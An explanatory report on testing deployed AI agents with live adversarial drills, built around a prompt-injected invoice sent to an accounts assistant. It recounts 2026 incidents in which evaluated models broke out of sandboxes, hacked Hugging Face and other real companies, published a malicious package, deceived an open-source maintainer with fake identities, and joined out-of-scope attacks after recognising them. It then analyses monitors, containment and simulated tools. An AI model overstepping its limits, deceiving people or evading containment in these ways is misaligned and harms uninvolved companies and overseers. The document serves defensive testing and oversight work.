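# Running live adversarial drills on deployed AI agents without causing the harm being tested for

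## What a live drill is, and how it can do harm

A live adversarial drill is an authorised test in which people attack or tempt a deployed AI agent, with its real tools, permissions and data, to see whether it will do something harmful. Organisations have run comparable exercises for years, sending their staff fake phishing emails and hiring hackers to break into their networks. But an agent may do the harmful thing during the drill, and if nothing stops it, the drill causes the damage the organisation wanted to prevent.

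### Agents, tools and hidden instructions

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps and acts through software tools. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes such a system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The scaffolding, which engineers also call a harness, passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

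The model on its own only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as send a message, run a program or pay an account. The change a tool call makes outside the agent is its side effect. Paying a supplier has a side effect, while looking up the supplier's address has almost none.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, contrasted agents with chatbots in *Agent Security RFI*, its March 2026 submission to NIST. People have to read a chatbot's answers to use them, so they check its work as they go. They let an agent take many actions before they hear back from it, and during that time it takes in search results, files and program output that nobody has vetted.

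Attackers exploit those inputs through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely. Programmers dealt with an older attack, SQL injection, by making databases keep commands apart from data, but a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In the worst case, an attacker could therefore do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

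### The accounts assistant

Suppose a firm runs an accounts assistant that reads the accounts mailbox, opens files on the shared drive and can pay suppliers. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) starts from a similar case, in which an organisation's agent handles email, meetings and payments, and the security team probes the agent for weaknesses before deployment.

In this firm the assistant is already in service. The security team sends the mailbox an invoice that looks ordinary but contains hidden instructions to forward the payroll file to an outside address and pay an account the firm has never used. A sound assistant processes the invoice without following the hidden instructions, and may flag them to a clerk. If the assistant is hijacked, it sends every employee's salary details to a stranger and then makes the payment.

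### Other ways of looking for the same trouble

Firms and developers already use several methods that overlap with a live drill, and each would miss something about this assistant.

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. Developers often run it with safeguards switched off, since a refusal would hide what the model is able to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes outside testers working with models in that state, and the tests that reached real computer systems in the summer of 2026 were capability evaluations of this kind, not drills on agents in service. An evaluation can show that a model is able to plan a fraud, but not whether the accounts assistant would carry one out with its safeguards on and its own permissions.

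A live drill is most similar to a penetration test, which NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with an adversary's own tools and techniques. A penetration test on ordinary software can find an unpatched server that lets an intruder into the mailbox, but it will not reveal that an assistant with valid credentials obeys instructions in an invoice.

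Passive monitoring means watching the agent's normal work without attacking it. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. One reason is that failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Monitoring can catch an attack in progress, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond to one that nobody has tried yet.

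A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. The programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. An attack that succeeds on one invoice in ten would not qualify, though an accounts department would still want to know about it. A bounty can find weaknesses that all of a vendor's customers share, but it will miss one that comes from a single firm's set-up.

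### Why test in service at all

Most adversarial testing of agents happens in settings safer than a live deployment. When NIST staff measured agent hijacking in January 2025, they used AgentDojo, a framework that simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank) and the tools in each. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on production agents, also kept its experiments in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to contain a test's effects.

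Red Hat, a software company, objected to simulation in August 2026 when it introduced its own testing framework, MiDojo. It argued that anyone who rebuilds an agent's world inside a simulator is testing a copy instead of the agent in use. Resistance to attack depends on the model, the harness, the tools, the data and how they interact, so a model that passes a scan on its own can fail once somebody connects it to a tool that reads poisoned data. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) criticises AgentDojo on similar grounds, because its tools are static and the attacks are written into fixed outputs, but it proposes a better simulation, with more than 50 full environments that testers can reset.

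A good copy probably catches most flaws in a product, but it is much less likely to catch flaws in how one firm has deployed it. The accounts assistant may have access to the payroll folder because somebody granted it in a hurry. A payment limit may exist in the written policy but be missing from the configuration. The clerk who approves new payees may approve anything the assistant has prepared without checking it. These permissions, data, connected tools, settings and people come together only in the deployed system, and nobody can copy a mistake into a simulator without knowing about it first. The US General Services Administration accepted the same reasoning for ordinary software in 2012. A revision from that year, recorded in its *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022), requires testers to work on production systems so that the results reflect the real risks.

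The closest published example of a live drill on agents shows how much such details can matter. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six agents that had working email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. A researcher who was not its owner pressed one agent, Ash, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash's set-up was incomplete and lacked a tool for deleting email. After asking for confirmation, Ash wiped its entire local mail set-up instead. A simulation with a working delete function would not have produced that failure.

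The researchers set out to show that failures exist, without estimating how often they occur. Their tests did harm even though they took place in a laboratory, with agents that had no customers or suppliers.

### What a drill can damage

A live drill will probably harm the firm's own data and systems first. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher sent an agent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the owner confirmed that the mail server could no longer handle the load. The accounts drill could obviously lose the firm money, but it could also expose private data. If the assistant just opens the real payroll file, everyone's salary enters the model's input and very likely the drill's logs, where testers who shouldn't see it can read it.

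Live drills can also harm customers and other outsiders who never agreed to take part. One researcher posed as Ash's owner, described an invented emergency involving a named man and asked the agent to spread the word. Ash emailed defamatory claims about the man to its full mailing list and beyond, and within minutes recipients were writing to ask about the message. It also tried to post the claims on a public social network for agents, but failed only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. An accounts assistant could send a similar message to the suppliers and customers in its address book, who would have no reason to suspect it was part of a test.

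Some damage outlasts the drill. When Shapira and colleagues asked the agent Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Another researcher planted a list of banned members in a rules document that Ash followed, and Ash removed people from the chat server. In a real firm, changes like these would keep affecting the agent's work after the drill ended. Changes to an agent's memory are especially easy to miss. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make persistent changes outside the agent system, and memory is inside that system. A drill could therefore block every outside effect and still leave behind an assistant that has stored a fraudulent account number as a trusted supplier's.

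Finally, a drill uses up defenders' attention. In August 2018 the US Democratic National Committee announced an attempt to hack its voter database, then withdrew the claim that same night. The supposed attack was a fake login page from a simulated phishing test that the committee had not authorised, as Good reported in *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database an unauthorized phishing* (2018). By then a security company and a cloud provider had raised the alarm and the party had contacted law enforcement. The Michigan Democratic Party had organised the test without telling the national committee, according to a Washington Post source cited by NBC Boston. No data was lost, but defenders spent a day or more responding to the test. UK government guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, suggests that organisations may mark testers' network addresses as trusted to avoid such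 confusion, unless the purpose is to test the response.

Confused defenders can also do the damage themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner saw two agents replying to each other without end, panicked, and took one of them down. It turned out a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### When has the agent failed?

Before starting a live drill, a firm that wants to learn from it without causing harm has to decide at what point the agent has shown enough to count as failing. It also has to determine whether anyone can intervene after that point to prevent the harm.

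For the accounts assistant, the chain starts when the invoice arrives. The assistant reads the hidden text, opens the payroll file, and issues a tool call to email the file to the outside address. The mail server then sends the email, and a stranger reads the file. The payment follows a similar path.

An agent hasn't failed just because it read the hidden text, although the test is only meaningful if it did. Red Hat has MiDojo mark a run as not applicable, instead of passed, when the attack never reached the agent. Even working through the text is weak evidence of failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher sent an agent a message with encoded instructions, and the agent decoded them, identified them as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass them on. Opening the payroll file is ambiguous, since an accounts assistant may have good reason to open it.

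The tool call names the file and the recipient, or the account and the amount, before anything has left the firm. In most cases, it therefore completes the evidence of failure before the harm is done. The agent's own report is weaker evidence. Anthropic separates the transcript of a test from its outcome. An agent may say in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but its owner then found the email still in the online mailbox.

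Whether there is time to stop an action after the tool call depends on the action. A payment is easy to stop if it waits in a queue until someone releases it. When the assistant asks to pay the unknown account, the security team sees the amount and account number in the queue and cancels the request. The firm has learned what it needed to, and no money has moved. Developers already block actions at this point in their own testing. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has run a classifier that, when it flags an attempt to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs and alerts a human. The block has to cover everything that follows, though. If the assistant also emails the supplier to confirm that the money is on its way, holding the payment doesn't stop the email.

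Persuasion is much harder to test without harm. Suppose the hidden text tells the assistant to talk a clerk out of phoning the supplier to check the new account details. If the firm counts writing such a message as failure, the team can simply hold the assistant's first message and read it. But if the firm wants to know whether the assistant would succeed, somebody who is open to persuasion has to read the messages, because the result depends on how the clerk reacts and what the assistant writes next when the clerk hesitates. Deceiving the clerk is then both the evidence and the harm, so the team cannot step in between them, and telling the clerk afterwards that it was a drill does not undo the deception.

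## How safety tests reached real systems in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models attacked real, uninvolved companies and people during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The tests were capability evaluations rather than live drills. The testers ran them without the usual filters against hacking and told the models to break into something, which a deployed accounts assistant would not normally be asked to do.

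A firm can learn very little about its own agent from how often the models misbehaved. After its incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models would compromise systems outside their task, first in its bare research set-up and then with the harness and standing instructions of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up cut the tendency to less than one percent of its level in the research set-up.

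The testers' mistakes are much more relevant to drills on deployed agents, because a firm can make the same ones even when the agent has all its safeguards on. The testers misjudged what would contain the models, often didn't state the limits of the exercise, and noticed the trouble late.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. The model proves the attack worked by retrieving a "flag", secret data on the target machine. In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through one internal service.

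That service was the weak point. Agents need packages to do their work, so instead of giving them internet access, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which fetches packages from public registries and stores them. All the agents shared this service, and it had a connection to the outside.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents that couldn't get a file they needed during training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package service. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

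On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents continued for another week, until their traffic took the service down late on 4 July. Investigators discovered only then that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit a separate, previously unknown flaw.

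Once outside, they looked for anything related to their tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from one worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. They also used a stranger's account on a storage service to store files, and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal to relay traffic.

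Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The alert was about their interference with OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in.

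Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The counts are approximate because the researchers had some 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

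OpenAI attributes the attack to agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off the internet would probably not have prevented the attack.

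Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that some training tasks had faulty tools or missing files, and that models had earned rewards for working around these faults in unintended ways. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did (Anthropic, 2026).

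The evaluation also affected a later test. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left on the package service after breaking in, and used it to regain administrator access.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 evaluation runs and had found three incidents by the next day. A fourth was identified in August. The four incidents involved seven runs and four versions of Claude, Anthropic's model.

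All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built the environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

The case with the most serious effects, according to Anthropic's July report, involved a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real company's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions trying and failing to break into its intended target, then found and attacked the real company's web application. It downloaded every user's email address and deleted a user's account. Three other runs attacked the same company, and the four runs together reached a database holding several hundred rows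 of production data.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed firms it wasn't targeting. To reach its fictional target, it published a malicious software package on the real PyPI, the registry from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

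The third model, an internal research prototype, lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

The earliest of the incidents was the fourth, in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command for giving up from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also found a machine belonging to an outside party, gained administrator access, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model ran out of tokens.

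Anthropic missed this case in July because the AI agent that searched the records for its first review overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them while gathering material for an independent review by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though there may be milder cases.

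In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it gave those statements too much weight, and that the models were also biased towards carrying on in their reasoning and acted recklessly.

Meta also had trouble with an Irregular test environment. On 5 August, it said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed that company's internal systems. Irregular called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's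 *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

Irregular also told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Internet access had again been left open by mistake, and the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, according to the OpenAI statement that Willison quotes in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Mistakes at a single supplier had let models from three developers onto the internet, but the developers were still responsible for their own decisions. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards and how it detects anomalies while they run.

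### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they had no need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI wanted to know what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so it let them download tools from the open internet and switched off the developers' filters.

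In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had run the two models a similar number of times (43 and 35).

In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. In another incident, a member of the public suspected an agent's malicious code and opened it in an isolated environment.

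AISI has found no evidence that real-world harm resulted. That assessment is a little generous if deceiving someone counts as harm, as it did for the clerk in the accounts drill, because an agent used invented people to deceive a maintainer who had never agreed to take part. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

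The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the agents had already been active for three days.

The runs weren't independent of one another, so ten in 122 isn't a reliable failure rate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so counting them as separate failures would overstate how often an agent begins such activity unprompted.

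### Isolation broken, assumed and waived

The three organisations lost control in different ways, and they also differed in how they found out.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of isolation | Agents broke through a shared package service | Staff assumed it, but the internet was open | AISI waived it to make the test realistic |
| Outside activity before discovery | 8 to 19 July, after earlier access in May | January to August in the longest case | 25 to 28 July |
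| First sign | Alert about OpenAI's own systems | Search of stored transcripts | Alert about outgoing data |

OpenAI had built a real barrier, but it relied too much on one service that every agent could use and attack. OpenAI is now adding separate layers of isolation, so that a breach of one doesn't open the rest. A firm could easily recreate the original weakness by testing a copy of its accounts assistant that shares a mail server or login system with the real one, because the copy would look separate until it used the shared system.

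In Anthropic's case, the models found the connection already open. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and it now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The name clashes were a separate mistake that a web search might have caught. A security team that invents a supplier for a fake invoice runs the same risk, because the supplier's email address may already belong to someone.

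AISI's containment worked as designed, and none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox. The failure was an earlier decision to accept the risk of open internet access, which AISI had made with previous generations of models. By its own account, it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

Of the three, this is the closest to a live drill. A security team that tests the accounts assistant with its real permissions can't rely on a sandbox to contain it, so the team has to limit individual actions instead. AISI plans similar limits for its cyber ranges, using network controls fine enough to restrict what agents can reach while keeping the exercise realistic.

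### Tasks, limits and late alarms

Many of the agents went outside the test environment after getting stuck. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to work longer. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model had either lost its target or spent a long time failing to break into it. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

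The difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain this behaviour. AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Mythos 5 decided to publish its package within about the first 70 actions of a run of nearly 1,900.

Still, letting a model abandon a task seems to help. Anthropic replayed the research prototype's run with one change, a command that let the model quit a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. An assistant in a drill that blocks actions also needs a way to report the problem and stop. Otherwise, if the security team holds its payment, the assistant may treat the hold as an obstacle and look for another way to pay.

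Testers had also told the agents too little about the limits of the exercise. None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems were in scope. AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed those instructions. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

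Its later experiments only partly support that. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 run with a forceful note that access was prohibited, the model left the real company alone. With Mythos 5, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task worked 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next move, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The researchers had interrupted a model that was already committed to its plan, so an instruction at the start might work better. But the original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an opening instruction would soon have been many turns back.

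The OpenAI case is harder to blame on unclear limits, because Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined it anyway. Firms should state the scope of a drill, since doing so takes almost no effort and stops some agents, but they can't count on it to contain the drill.

The last shared weakness was late detection. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. AISI caught its agents through general security monitoring and had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. Both organisations have since turned to monitors that can block an action during a test.

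OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert did arrive on 27 June, and the people who answered it understood much of what was happening. Word of the message board and its implications didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

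A new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the better alarm. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. A security team can adopt the same rule for its accounts drill and, before anyone sends the invoice, name the person who will decide whether to pause.

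## Sandboxes and simulated tools

An agent in a sandbox still needs replies to its tool calls, because it uses them to choose its next step. To provide these replies, testers can have a language model imitate each tool, write scripts that stand in for the tools, run a full copy of the working system, or leave the agent in the real system and filter what goes out.

To compare them, suppose the accounts assistant has followed the hidden text in the invoice and issued a tool call to pay £4,800 to an account the firm has never used.

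### Tools imitated by a language model

The easiest set-up to build has no payment system. When the assistant calls the payment tool, the harness sends the call and a description of the tool to a second language model, which generates a plausible reply, such as a confirmation with a reference number. The assistant reads the confirmation and carries on. No money can move, because nothing in the set-up has access to any.

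ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, pioneered the use of a language model to simulate an agent's tools. It used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools from 36 toolkits and tested agents on 144 cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for real sandboxes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu detected to be real-world risks.

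Nearly a third of the alarms (31.2%) were therefore false. This figure is a share of the reported failures, although Li and colleagues call it a false positive rate, and it doesn't show how many real failures the method missed. A security team could reasonably use simulated tools to search many situations quickly, then check any failures it finds in a more reliable set-up.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AgentDojo* that a prompt injection might fool the language model simulating a tool as well as the agent being tested. For example, if hidden text in an invoice reaches the model simulating a payment system, that model may stop replying as a payment system would. They raised the same objection to having a language model judge the result.

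Models that imitate tools are also bad at keeping track of what a call changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the new state. The models almost always got the state right when the call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of cases when it should have changed something. Their replies were often convincing anyway. Among calls that required three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in at least half of the cases where they got the state wrong.

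A single payment has to lower the balance, add a ledger entry and mark the invoice as paid. A simulated tool might confirm the payment but later show the invoice as unpaid. If the agent then pays again, it is reacting to a fault in the test.

The scores are somewhat harsh, because Liu and colleagues required an exact match, even for details such as timestamps that no model could have predicted, and ran the models without extended reasoning for their main results. But they also made the task easier by supplying the full state before every call, whereas an imitating model in a long test may have to reconstruct it from the conversation. *Gecko* (2026) describes a compromise in which the software keeps an estimate of the current state and gives it to the imitating model with each call.

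The quality of a simulated tool's replies hardly matters when a drill tests only whether an agent is willing to act, regardless of whether the action would work. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan et al., 2026) tested this willingness by giving one agent a harmful task that it could pass on to a second agent with tools. The simulated tool layer answered every call with an invented reply in the correct format, as if the call had succeeded. When GPT-5 played both agents, the second one fully complied in its text output on 49% of the 49 tasks but made a malicious tool call on only 35%, a difference that the text alone would not have shown.

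A tool layer like this never obstructs the agent, though, so it can't show what the accounts assistant would do if the bank rejected the payment. Several of the agents in the summer's incidents acted outside their limits after getting stuck.

Simulated tools are probably most useful for behaviour too dangerous to test any other way. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Hugging Face attack, another language model simulated every tool call, so the outside companies under attack existed only as text.

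### Scripted tools with stored state

A scripted tool is a short program that reads and writes stored records. When the assistant calls the tool to pay £4,800, the program subtracts the amount from a balance, adds a transaction to a list and returns a confirmation. If the assistant checks the balance ten steps later, it gets the lower figure.

AgentDojo, the framework in which NIST staff measured hijacking, is the best-known example. It keeps invented emails, calendars, files and bank transactions as data in memory. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and combined them with attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. This produced 629 security cases. After each run, a fixed check inspects the records for what the attacker wanted, such as the transfer, so the result doesn't depend on a model's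 opinion or the agent's report.

The tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also update records in memory, and they never contact real services or use real credentials.

A scripted tool can only do what somebody wrote into it. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built scripted copies of the tools in Lark, a workplace collaboration service. They compared the copies with the real service on 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded. Scripts written from the documentation alone matched Lark on whether a call succeeded only 58% of the time. These scripts rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and returned generic error messages in place of Lark's specific ones.

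The researchers then made real calls to the service through test accounts, including deliberately faulty ones, and had a language model write new scripts from the recorded responses. Agreement rose to 94%. The sample is small and covers one service, but the gap is large. Accurate error messages matter in a drill because the agent uses them to decide what to do next. A message that the payee is not on the approved list might prompt the assistant to add the payee, while "request failed" might just prompt it to try again.

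Scripted worlds also tend to be simple. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks average about 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications, and that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan. AgentDojo's data also contains few harmless instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user.

That defence would be useless in a real accounts mailbox, because suppliers regularly send legitimate instructions, such as to quote a purchase order number or send the remittance advice to a different office. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* include helpful instructions that the agent encounters as it works. On these tasks, two defences that filter out suspected injections, ProtectAI and PIGuard, blocked so much that the agents completed almost none of their work.

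### A full copy of the working system

A firm can also run second copies of its mail server, shared drive and accounts software, load them with copied data and connect the assistant to them. The payment call then goes to a copy of the accounts software the firm uses every day. If new payees need approval, the software rejects the call with its usual message. If somebody forgot to switch that rule on, the software prepares the payment and sends it to a dummy bank service.

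A copy of the real software includes its rules and error messages, so nobody has to script them. The copy also includes some unnoticed mistakes if the team copies the actual configuration rather than rebuilding it from the written policy. Permissions are harder to copy because many firms manage them in a central login system. Connecting the copy to the live login system would weaken the isolation. If the team gives the copy its own login system, the assistant has only the permissions that the team remembered to recreate.

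Li, Fung and colleagues examined 40 safety benchmarks for agents and classed only five as running in containers (isolated packages of software) or on live systems. They counted generously, since they included AgentDojo. A clearer example is OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging tool inside containers and sets them 356 tasks.

A copied system doesn't include the people the agent works with. If a clerk would normally approve a payment, the team has to approve it automatically, play the clerk, or have a language model play the clerk.

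### The real system with outgoing connections filtered

Testers can also leave the assistant in its normal environment, with its real mailbox and permissions, and filter what it sends out. The simplest filter blocks every outgoing network connection except those on a short list. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

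With such a filter, the payment call reaches the firm's real accounts software, which records the payment and tries to contact the bank. The filter blocks the connection, and the assistant gets an error.

However, everything the assistant did inside the network still took effect. The ledger now contains a payment that the bank never received. If the assistant also opened the payroll file or emailed a colleague, the filter did not stop it, because neither action crossed the edge of the network.

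MiDojo, Red Hat's testing framework, filters much closer to the agent. According to Red Hat, it puts a fake tool in front of each real one, and the fake tool can forward a call, add an attack to the reply, capture the action, or combine these. In the accounts drill, the fake mail tool could fetch the real inbox and insert the poisoned invoice into the reply, so the invoice would never be in the real mailbox, where a clerk might act on it. The fake payment tool would capture the request for £4,800 and return a confirmation.

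The tester decides which parts of the agent's environment are real and which are staged. Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues write in *MiDojo* that the staged parts can be anything from records in memory to sandboxed containers. This flexibility creates a danger that AgentDojo doesn't have. If a tester mistakenly sets the payment tool to forward calls to the real service, the firm pays the attacker's account.

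MiDojo can keep almost everything the agent reads real, but the harmful action is simulated. A made-up payment confirmation is no more realistic than one from ToolEmu, and an agent that checks the real ledger will not find the payment. The team can either end the run at the captured call or fake every later reply that would reveal the payment never happened. Ending the run is usually enough for a payment, because the tool call already shows what the agent decided to do.

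### What each construction loses

| | Imitated tools | Scripted tools | Full copy | Filtered real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent state over long tasks | Poor, worse with several changes at once | Good within what the script covers | Good | Good until a blocked or faked call |
| Error messages | Plausible inventions | Only those in the script | Real, except from outside services | Real inside the firm, artificial at the filter |
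| Delays | Unrelated to the real service | Usually none | Real for internal software only | Real until the filter steps in |
| Clutter | Whatever the model invents | Usually little | As much as the team copies | Real |
| Other people's reactions | Invented | Scripted or absent | Absent unless someone plays them | Real, so people can be deceived |
| Permissions | Described in words | Chosen by the tester | Those the team managed to copy | Real |

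Delays are easy to overlook in a simulation. A real transfer may stay pending until the next working day, and an assistant that sees no result might send it again. A simulated tool that confirms every transfer within a second won't reveal this fault, which could cost the firm more than a rare attack.

No way of building a sandbox provides realistic human reactions without involving humans. Replaying real conversations restores some of the clutter of a real environment, but the people in a recording can't respond to anything new. An agent can also recognize from gaps like these that it is in a test.

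### Checking the isolation and the task before a run

Anthropic's summer incidents showed that a designer's claim that a sandbox is sealed is not enough reason to rely on it. In August 2026, Anthropic published practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It doesn't require customers who use safeguarded models to follow them, but much of the advice suits a firm that runs drills on its own agent.

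By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and should connect only to the model's API, the service through which software sends requests to the model. The API keys should stay outside, so that an agent searching the sandbox's files can't find them. One way to arrange this is to run the harness outside too, as AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, does. Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox and sends only the model's commands into it.

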